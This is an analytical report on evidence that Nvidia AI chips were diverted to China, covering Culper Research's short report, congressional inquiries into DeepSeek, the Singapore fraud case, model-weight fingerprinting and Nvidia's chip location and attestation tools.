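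On 13 May 2026 Culper Research (2026) announced that it was short Nvidia, meaning that it would profit if the share price fell, and published a report on what it called the company's China problem. Its main allegation was that over 20 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, the year to 25 January 2026, "remained driven by China". Huang had told investors in October 2025 that Nvidia was "100% out of China". Nvidia's compute revenue for the year was roughly $160 billion, so Culper was alleging more than $30 billion of Chinese demand.

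Culper drew on company filings in Singapore and Malaysia, commercial trade records, analysts' estimates and interviews with unnamed people, including former Nvidia employees. The filings and trade records are the strongest evidence because others can check them. They show that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the customer under investigation, imported $4.6 billion of goods between December 2024 and January 2026, about $4 billion of it from Aivres, a server maker in California. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, a Chinese group on the Entity List indirectly holds about a third of Aivres, but Culper does not allege that Aivres broke the law.

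The $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro indictment and the $4.6 billion of Malaysian imports total about $7 billion. That is less than a quarter of the amount Culper alleges, even assuming that every server was for Chinese users and that Nvidia received the full price of each.

Culper otherwise relied on other people's estimates. The text reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* cites Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, who thought at least 25 per cent of Nvidia's chips ultimately met Chinese demand. But Luria made that estimate in mid-2025, with about half of the fiscal year still to come. Culper also cites a Wells Fargo note that China had once accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue, but that figure describes the period before the restrictions. A former Nvidia employee at director level put the share after April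 2025 at 20 to 40 per cent. Only this last estimate covers the right period, but the employee is anonymous, so nobody outside Culper can ask how they knew.

#### How much of it would be diversion

Culper Research attributes the 20 per cent to both "illegal GPU diversion" and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, but does not give the share of each. The former employee described people shipping servers labelled as ordinary IT equipment, as well as companies abroad that "just rent to China". Renting out chips abroad was mostly lawful at the time, so the seriousness of the allegation depends on the split.

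A rough calculation from other estimates of smuggling suggests that diversion cannot explain most of Culper's figure unless smuggling grew several times over in 2025. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. At $30,000 each, that is $4.2 billion, or less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026. Even 400,000 chips would come to only 7.5 per cent. If Culper's figure is right, most of it must be remote access and other use outside China, with perhaps some H20s that Nvidia lawfully sold in China in the first ten weeks of the fiscal year.

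#### Nvidia's figure

Nvidia had not answered the report when Maher wrote about it a few days later. By November, commentators were contrasting Culper's figure with Nvidia's statement that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Estrada (2026) pointed out in *A Short Seller Says China Drove “Over 20%” of Nvidia’s Compute Sales* that both figures can be true, because selling a chip to a buyer in Southeast Asia does not count as a sale to China even if someone later moves the chip there. Nvidia's figure also leaves out Blackwell chips and covers a quarter after the year in dispute.

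Nvidia's accounts do not show where its chips end up either, because the company assigns revenue to countries by the location of its customers' headquarters, which Maher describes as normal practice among American chip companies. A server that goes from Nvidia to a Californian server maker and on to Malaysia therefore counts as an American sale. In the summer of 2025 Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore, and said that 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre products in that sum were for customers based in the United States. Supermicro and Aivres are both based in the United States, so that figure does not show that the products stayed there. Huang's "zero" may well have been accurate for direct sales, but investors could learn little from it about where the chips went.

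#### What Culper stood to gain

Culper told readers to expect it to trade in Nvidia's shares immediately after publication. It could have profited from a quick fall in the share price even if the 20 per cent figure later proved wrong, and a single large number is more likely to cause such a fall than separate figures for smuggling and renting. Culper's founder, Christian Lamarco, told reporters that his work was not a public good, according to The Straits Times' *This trader raised alarm about Nvidia’s China entanglements months ago* (2026).

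Nvidia's shares rose on the day of the report. Hong (2026) reported in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that by mid-November they were 27.9 per cent below their May peak. The fall alone does not show that the report was right, since investors could have sold for other reasons, but several commentators treated it as a vindication.

Culper's record is little help in judging the claim. Shares it bet against from 2021 onwards had fallen by an average of only 3 per cent by the end of each campaign, according to Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research’s Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?*. People named in two of its 2025 reports deny its claims and have defamation suits pending. The risk of more suits gives Culper some reason to be careful.

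Within three weeks, Senator Warren quoted the 20 per cent figure in her June letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee published. She correctly described it as a short seller's allegation but offered no further evidence for it. Warren has her own political aims on AI. According to Hendrix, she told the December hearing that she would fight for "aggressive action" on AI in the next Congress.

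### Checks that do not depend on the speaker

In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a study based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS benefits from attention, as any campaigning group does, but a sceptic could check the same records, and a Chinese university has no obvious reason to invent a purchase that embarrasses it.

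The amounts are tiny beside Culper's.

| Evidence | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culper's allegation | Over $30 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Diversion and use through intermediaries, combined |
| Malaysian imports cited by Culper | $4.6 billion | December 2024 to January 2026 | Equipment arriving in Malaysia, whether or not it moved on |
| Supermicro indictment | At least $510 million | April to May 2025 | Servers that prosecutors say went to China |
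| C4ADS, shipments | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 | GPUs sent on through third countries |
| C4ADS, universities | $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chips bought by Chinese institutions |

C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. This is reasonable, because it could count only chips named in the documents, and a competent smuggler would leave the model off the paperwork. The study is good evidence that diversion happens by several routes, but its totals are a poor guide to the amount.

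Reporters have used company registers in a similar way. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. CBS fairly described this as giving China potential access to the technology. A sale within the United States is not normally an export, so Chinese ownership alone does not show that either company diverted chips. It does show that the address of a customer's headquarters can establish very little.

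Nvidia's own evidence is harder to check. In a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, Huang said that the company had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", as Hong quotes him. This was more careful than the video's title, because it described the result of a search. But to judge that result, an outsider would need to know which sites Nvidia chose, whether it warned them and what its staff could open.

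Huang's admission in December 2026 still needs checking, even though people seldom say things that damage their own position unless they are true. He was under oath, and a further denial would have been riskier after the guilty pleas in Texas. Mollman reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. That claim serves Nvidia's interest, and nothing he conceded about smugglers makes it more likely to be true.

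## Congress's questions after DeepSeek

A congressional committee can ask Nvidia and its customers for their records, whereas reporters and short sellers have to work from what the companies disclose. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up the subject of Nvidia's chips in January 2025. DeepSeek, then little known, had just released R1, an AI model that rivalled the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to develop. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value in response, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

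US export controls were supposed to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. R1 therefore suggested that DeepSeek either needed fewer chips than its American rivals or had more than the controls should have allowed. Only the second possibility could involve diversion, and only if DeepSeek got the extra chips unlawfully.

### The chips DeepSeek was said to have

DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 H800s for training. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, could lawfully buy that chip until November 2023, as the technology site Xataka On explains. The number is plausible for a single training run. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours for V3, the model on which it built R1, and 2,048 chips could supply those in 57 days. But according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the widely quoted cost of about $5 million leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments,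 later fine-tuning and running the finished model. DeepSeek could therefore have told the truth about the final run and still have owned many more chips.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that it had at least 60,000.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | When a Chinese company could buy it without a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
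| H800 | 10,000 | Until November 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | In practice, never |

If the estimate is right, five-sixths of DeepSeek's chips could have been bought lawfully. The A100s are the best documented, because DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 in a 2024 paper. The H100s are the only type on the list that nobody could lawfully have sold to DeepSeek. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed DeepSeek had "access to" about 10,000 H100s, which could include chips rented abroad.

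Some commentators put the number of H100s at 50,000. They may have misread the same estimate, since the H800s, H20s and H100s in the table, all Hopper-generation chips, add up to 50,000.

In June 2025 Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Nvidia told Reuters that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. A senior US official said in the same story that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in South East Asian data centres, but would not say whether it had evaded the controls. In mid-2025 the public evidence that DeepSeek had smuggled chips consisted of one firm's estimate and anonymous sources' claims, and there was even less evidence that it had used chips remotely.

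### The committee's letters and report

On 29 January 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). They said DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the export controls. They did not yet allege smuggling. They asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20, and they wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries cracked down on shipments to China.

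By April the House Select Committee on the CCP was putting more weight on smuggling. In its 16 April report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export" to China. A company could have such chips without breaking US law, because the A100 and H800 had been lawful to sell to China before they were restricted. The endnotes cite SemiAnalysis for the number of chips and press articles for most of the rest. The committee cited its own documents on DeepSeek's ownership and its alleged copying of American models, but none on how the company got its chips.

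The House Select Committee on the CCP soon used firmer language, although its evidence had not changed. On the day of the report, it told the press in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that the chips "may have been obtained in circumvention" of US controls. Nine days later, it wrote in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors.

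In July the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) returned to its first explanation. Objecting to renewed sales of the H20, it wrote that the chip had "directly enabled" R1. It cited its April report for this, but that report had only listed H20s among the chips DeepSeek probably had. If lawfully sold H20s made R1 possible, Washington needed tighter limits on what Nvidia could sell, and catching more smugglers would not have helped much.

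The April press release also accused Nvidia of "corporate complicity", saying Huang had ordered a modified chip to exploit gaps in the rules. Nvidia did build chips to fit just inside the limits, and it is fair to say that it was working against the policy's purpose. BIS apparently agreed, since it lowered the limits a year later. But a company that designs a product to meet a published limit is complying with the rule, and a Chinese buyer doesn't need to smuggle a chip that Nvidia can lawfully sell it.

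#### The demands on Nvidia

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia on the day the report came out. The law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) lists their three requests: a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries that had bought certain AI chips, Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek, and any contracts with Chinese organisations under US restrictions. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025) adds that the customer list was to cover buyers of more than 499 AI chips since 2020 in 11 Asian countries, and that the committee also wanted to know who ultimately used the chips. Nvidia had two weeks to respond, until 30 April.

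The threshold would have excluded many small buyers. A company could buy 62 servers with eight GPUs each, worth roughly $19 million to $31 million, and stay off the list. A smuggler could use several front companies and keep each one below the threshold.

Nvidia immediately answered that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". It later gave the committee documents, and Moolenaar quoted from some of them in January 2026. Neither side appears to have published the list of customers.

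### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

The committee's main evidence from Nvidia's own accounts was about Singapore. In the quarter to 27 October 2024, 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from invoices sent there, making Singapore its largest market after the United States (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Singapore has about six million people and could not have been using nearly that many chips.

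At the time, Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address; it now uses the location of the customer's headquarters. In its filing for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia reported a separate figure for goods physically shipped to Singapore. A Singaporean minister gave parliament a lower figure in February 2025.

| Measure | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
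| Billed to Singapore, quarter to October 2024 | 22% | $7.7 billion |
| Billed to Singapore, fiscal 2025 | 18% | $23.7 billion |
| Shipped to Singapore, fiscal 2025, according to Nvidia | Under 2% | Under $2.6 billion |
| Delivered in Singapore, according to the minister | Under 1% | Under $1.3 billion, if the share is of fiscal 2025 revenue |

For fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed at least $21 billion to Singapore for products that it sent elsewhere. The committee wrote that this "raises questions" about whether Chinese customers were arranging diversion. Nvidia said that the billing address often belongs to a subsidiary of an American customer, and that the products go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China.

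The gap between what Nvidia bills to Singapore and what it ships there could result from either legitimate purchases or diversion. If an American cloud company pays for $100 million of servers through its Singapore office and installs them in Virginia, Nvidia records $100 million billed to Singapore and nothing shipped there. It would record the same figures for Singapore if a front company there paid the same amount, took delivery in Malaysia and sent the servers on to Shenzhen. Nvidia's assurance that it does not ship these products to China refers to the first delivery, so it would be true in both cases.

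In a third case, a Singaporean company buys its servers from an American server maker. Nvidia sold its chips to the server maker, so the purchase appears in neither of Nvidia's figures for Singapore, wherever the servers go next. Even if Nvidia could account for every dollar of the $21 billion, smugglers could still be moving chips through Singapore.

The committee also plotted China's and Singapore's shares of Nvidia's revenue over time. In January 2022 China's share was 25 per cent and Singapore's was under 5 per cent, but their positions reversed after the controls began. According to Nvidia's annual filings, its recorded sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, but China's share halved because total revenue grew almost fivefold. Some Chinese demand may have moved to Singapore, but Singapore's growing share is weak evidence of this, because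 American cloud companies were spending far more in the same years.

### The prosecution in Singapore

The committee's report said that the Singapore case, then two months old, was about the export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in breach of US controls. But the charges were for fraud, and the Reuters article that the committee cited said that the media had linked the case to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic made much the same mistake two weeks later. The committee also noted that the arrests followed its January letter, but Singapore's home affairs minister said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which had not come from any country.

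The case has since grown. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, sets out the allegations as they stood in July 2026. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of a group of companies called Aperia falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. They accuse a fourth person, Li Ming, of telling Supermicro that a company named Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and of falsely claiming to be its employee. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

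In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. They allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Five people and six companies now face charges, none of which has been proven.

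If each of the 917 servers held eight GPUs, there were about 7,300 chips, not far short of the number of H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek. But nobody has published evidence connecting these servers to DeepSeek. The authorities have said only that servers went on to Malaysia, that they probably contained items under US export control, and that the final destination was unknown.

Some of the hardware may never have reached China. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) cites a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Li had allegedly helped build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers. If the servers stayed in South East Asia and Chinese companies rented them, that part of the business would be remote access rather than smuggling, though lying to the suppliers could still be fraud under Singaporean law.

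Prosecutors allege lies to the server makers, one step down the supply chain from Nvidia. They do not say that anyone lied to Nvidia, which is not a defendant. The charges cover 15 months of purchases.

### Later claims about Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centres abroad. Nvidia called the story "farfetched" and said it had received no tips, but people who knew of such a scheme would have had little reason to tell it.

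In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. If the claim is right, the chips were diverted, because nobody had a licence to send Blackwells to China.

In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials also feared Chinese companies had bought the chips through subsidiaries abroad. Under BIS's interpretation of its 2023 rule, such purchases would also be diversion, even if the chips never entered China.

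The first public technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Unemployment Labs is a non-profit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. It studied the published weights of Chinese companies' models. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Developers first fill a model with random numbers, whose exact values depend partly on how the chip splits the job among its threads, the streams of calculation it runs in parallel. Training then alters the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue's group searched for the starting point and hardware set-up that best reproduced those traces.

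Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The group confirmed the result on real Blackwell hardware for two models, one of them DeepSeek's V4-Flash. This is much better evidence than an anonymous briefing, because anyone with the skill and a Blackwell chip can repeat the test. But Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the finding depends on one inferred number, the thread count, and that the group ruled out a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD for only one of the models. The traces also identify only the chip that created the starting numbers, though it is hard to see why a developer would then train the model on a different chip.

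The method cannot show where the chips were, because DeepSeek's weights would carry the same traces whether it had used smuggled Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, bought them through a subsidiary in Singapore or rented them in Malaysia. The first two would be diversion, but renting was mostly lawful until BIS changed the rules a week after Unemployment Labs published its findings.

### Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek

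On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about what the committee had found in Nvidia's records. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), he said that Nvidia's staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, which helped it train models efficiently on H800s, and that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model to businesses as a ready-made product. Nvidia's stated reasons for the relationship were to promote the wider AI "ecosystem" and to improve its own products.

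Moolenaar's best-known quotation from the records was "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which gave Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) its headline. He also quoted what he called internal boasting that V3 had needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both quotations match sentences in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, where DeepSeek was describing its own work. Nvidia's staff may have copied them into a summary. Moolenaar had presumably seen more of the records than he quoted, and Nvidia's help to DeepSeek may well have been extensive, but these two quotations are weak evidence of that.

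He did not claim the help was unlawful. He wrote that DeepSeek had appeared at the time to be a civilian research lab, that it was on no US blacklist, and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. His complaint was that Chinese military bodies had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models later. If Nvidia could not foresee that, he argued, its assurances about who would use its H200s were worth little.

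A weakness of this argument is that DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a Chinese military hospital can run one without any contact with the company. Even an honest certificate about who would use the chips would not have prevented that. The example better supports selling no advanced chips to Chinese AI companies, an outcome Moolenaar said he would accept.

Whether Nvidia aided diversion depends largely on which chips its engineers were helping with. The EAR forbid a company to service a product it knows was exported unlawfully. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before November 2023, Nvidia was helping a customer use chips it had bought lawfully. That help may still have weakened the controls, since a developer that trains more efficiently needs fewer chips. The case would be different if the engineers had knowingly helped DeepSeek run smuggled H100s, but Moolenaar mentioned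 only the H800 in connection with the support.

The episode weakens Nvidia's argument that smuggled chips are a bad investment because they come without its support. Engineers who have learned to get the most out of legally bought H800s, with or without Nvidia's help, can apply much of that knowledge to smuggled chips.

### What the committee learned about Nvidia

By early 2026 the committee had shown, largely from Nvidia's own records, that the company worked closely with DeepSeek and wanted to sell its models. It had published nothing showing that Nvidia sold DeepSeek a chip without a required licence or knew of any smuggled chips. Moolenaar had good reason to publish such evidence if he had found it, so its absence counts somewhat in Nvidia's favour, at least regarding DeepSeek.

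The absence matters much less to the question of diversion in general. Aperia bought from Dell, Supermicro and Asus, so even a complete list of Nvidia's own customers in Singapore might not have included it. The committee did ask who ultimately used the chips, but Nvidia could answer only from what its server makers had told it, and prosecutors say Aperia had lied to those server makers.

None of the three requests in the April letter was for Nvidia's customer audits, which might have been more useful than the records requested. According to Asia Times, The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in South East Asia. Both are among the three suppliers that Aperia allegedly deceived, and some of the alleged purchases came before Nvidia's request. The audit results could indicate what Nvidia had learned about diversion several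 months before Huang said there was no evidence of it.

The committee also did not settle what hardware Nvidia's engineers saw at DeepSeek. Engineers who help a company tune its training software usually need to know what hardware it has. Nvidia's engineers may have seen only H800s, which would support the company's denial that DeepSeek used H100s. Moolenaar did not say whether the records covered this, and by the time his committee questioned Huang in December 2026, attention had largely moved to Megaspeed.

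## What Nvidia can see after a sale

In 2025 Huang said that there was no evidence of diversion, but Nvidia had also said that it could not track products after selling them. The two statements weaken each other. A company that cannot see where its chips go would find no diversion even if it were happening. If Nvidia can track its chips, people may reasonably ask where it looked for diversion.

### Where the claim comes from

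In May 2025, Reuters wrote that Nvidia "has publicly claimed it cannot track its products after they are sold". This is the best-known version of the claim, and it appeared in a story about a chip-tracking bill planned by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman.

That wording is the reporter's. Nvidia's own seems to date from 2024, when, according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, the company said it "cannot track products after they are sold". It was talking about second-hand Jetsons, small computers for robots and drones, the cheapest of which costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia could easily lose track of one and still know a good deal about a server that costs a thousand times as much, so the remark is weak evidence of how well it could track data-centre chips.

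Asia Business Daily's *US Congress Pushes for Nvidia AI Chip Location Tracking* made a milder claim in 2025, that Nvidia could not fully track all the chips it had sold. This is hard to dispute, since hardly any manufacturer could fully track its products after selling them.

In December 2025 Nvidia wrote, clearly referring to data-centre chips, that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. But the statement covers only what Nvidia builds into the hardware, and it appeared in a post announcing software that reports on GPUs over the internet.

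"Cannot track" could mean that Nvidia has no technical means of finding a chip, that it has the means but does not use them, or that the means work only if the customer agrees. It would be unfair to blame Nvidia for not tracking chips in the first case, but in the second it is choosing not to.

### Sales, support and download records

Nvidia's sales records stop at the first buyer, so they are more useful for tracing a chip after someone has found it than for finding it. Each data-centre GPU has a serial number that software can read, so if customs officers find a server in the wrong country, Nvidia can presumably look up who bought the chips in it.

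A warranty claim can link a serial number to a more recent owner. But server makers often handle faults in the machines they build, so Nvidia may hear from the server maker rather than the owner. Someone with a smuggled chip has little reason to make a claim, because Nvidia would refuse to service the chip.

Support requests can reveal more. Nvidia's engineers commonly ask for a diagnostic file, and the company's standard tool for producing one records the GPU's model and serial number and the software on the machine. A request from a company unknown to Nvidia, about a chip it sold for use somewhere else, is a red flag. But as with warranty claims, Nvidia sees only the owners who ask it for help.

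A lack of requests for help might also be informative. At the rate of GPU faults that Meta reported, a customer with 1,000 H100s would have nearly 90 faults a year. If that customer never asked anyone for help, Nvidia might wonder whether the chips were where it thought they were. There are innocent explanations, such as good engineers and a stock of spares, so this would justify a visit but not much more.

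Driver downloads are Nvidia's weakest source of information about where its chips go after a sale. Anyone can download the drivers, the software that lets a computer use a GPU, without registering. Nvidia can see the internet address that requested the file, but one copy can serve thousands of machines, and the same driver runs several generations of chip. Many Chinese companies own Nvidia chips lawfully, so Nvidia would expect downloads from Shenzhen even if no chips had been diverted.

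Nvidia has published little about whether it searches any of these records for signs of diversion. Searching them would not require new technology or, in most cases, the customer's permission.

### What a visit can show

A post-shipment verification is an on-site check that products delivered to a customer are still there. Huang told the Senate that, on site visits, Nvidia compares the inventory in the data centre with what it shipped (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*).

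A visit gives Nvidia the most direct evidence available, and it works for any chip of any age. Visitors can count the servers to confirm that the right number is present, but matching serial numbers is much better because it confirms that these are the machines Nvidia's chips went into.

Visitors can detect a large loss by checking a sample of the machines. Suppose a customer should have 1,000 servers and 50 are missing. If Nvidia picks 60 serial numbers at random from its own records and asks to see those machines, it has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that is gone. If only five are missing, the chance is about 27 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a customer who has passed on a large part of an order than one who has sold a few servers. The calculation applies only if Nvidia, rather than the customer, chooses which machines to check.

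A successful check is evidence only that the servers were there that day. They could be moved the following week, and a visitor looking at a rack cannot tell which company is using it over the internet.

Nvidia also has to know a site exists before it can visit it. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang replied that the company was learning about them from media reports and did not yet know them all. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's data centres therefore provide no evidence about chips at affiliates it had not heard of.

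### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Location verification checks whether a chip is in or near the place its owner says it is. It works by timing the chip's reply to a message, and does not need a satellite receiver. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

For example, a trusted server in Singapore could test an owner's claim that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. Only the holder of the key can do this calculation, but others can check the result, so the reply shows which chip answered. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the chip cannot have prepared its answer in advance. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the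 reply.

The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's distance can be no more than

speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds limits the distance to 1,500 kilometres (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2). Light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre, at roughly 200,000 km/s, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The lower limit assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way. That is usually a safe assumption, but a cautious inspector would use 1,500 kilometres, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

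| Round trip | Greatest distance in vacuum | Greatest distance in fibre | If the server is in Singapore, could the chip be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km | Yes |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,000 km | Yes |

The last column uses the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies to Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. This rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. It does not show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,500 kilometres.

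The check can confirm that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. A chip that takes 100 milliseconds to reply could be almost anywhere on Earth, including close to the server. Showing that a chip was in Shanghai would require a quick reply to a server near Shanghai. The time the chip spends signing its reply also counts towards the total, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the maximum possible distance.

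Location checks are harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. This is a problem because Vietnam was one of the diversion routes in the C4ADS study.

Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of all of them. Even so, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light travels that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment can easily add more delay than that, so most results will be much rougher. They would usually be good enough to distinguish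 Malaysia from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city.

The result also depends on the key staying secret and the server being trustworthy. Voltgrid News warns that well-resourced adversaries might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Location verification cannot identify the user either. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a Chinese company or a Malaysian bank rents it, so the check does not help with remote access.

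A chip that does not reply to the check may be switched off, in a warehouse or on a network with no outside connection. A missing reply is not evidence of diversion if the owner never agreed to the check, but if a chip has replied every day for six months and then stops, that is a good reason to send somebody to look.

### Fleet Intelligence

In an initially unconfirmed report in December 2025, Reuters wrote that Nvidia had built software that estimated a GPU's location from how long messages took to travel between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* said that Nvidia had demonstrated the software only in private and that it was about as precise as ordinary services that guess a user's location from an internet address.

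Nvidia described the software publicly that month, in the post where it denied hardware tracking. It presented the product as a way to keep GPUs running well and did not mention smuggling. The service was opt-in, and customers would install it themselves. In May 2026 Nvidia made it generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence. The company now says it introduced the software in 2025, but in December 2025 it wrote that the software was still in development.

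The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a code from Nvidia's website. The agent reports the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload, errors and software versions. Nvidia says it collects only data about the machine and its condition. The reports go to a portal on Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them and download an inventory. The portal keeps them for a year unless the customer changes the setting.

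#### Identity and location

Fleet Intelligence also checks a chip's identity, in much the same way as the first half of a location check. Once a day, or on request, the GPU measures its firmware, the permanent software built into it, and signs the result with a key that Nvidia can recognise. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This process, called attestation, makes it hard to pass off one chip as another.

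Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the next generation, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 can send only unsigned reports, and Nvidia does not list the older A100 as supported. The Texas guilty pleas, in the best-proved smuggling case, involved H100s and H200s. Even if the owners of those chips had installed Fleet Intelligence, it would have provided only unsigned reports, which are weaker evidence.

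It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned until the customer puts it in a zone. The guide does not describe a timed challenge. The zone therefore records where the customer says the machine is, and an auditor would learn little from it about the machine's actual location.

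Yet when Nvidia announced wider use of the software on 30 November 2026, it said customers could verify "the identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. Perhaps Nvidia has added the timing method that Reuters described, or runs it separately. Since the reports travel over the internet, Nvidia's servers also receive an internet address with each one, which usually gives a fair idea of the country. How far a location report can be trusted depends on which of these methods produced it.

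#### What Nvidia can do with the reports

Nvidia says the agent can only read data and cannot change how a GPU is set up or operates. If that is right, Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, wherever it is. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outside programmers can check this claim about the agent, but not the chip's firmware or the software on Nvidia's servers.

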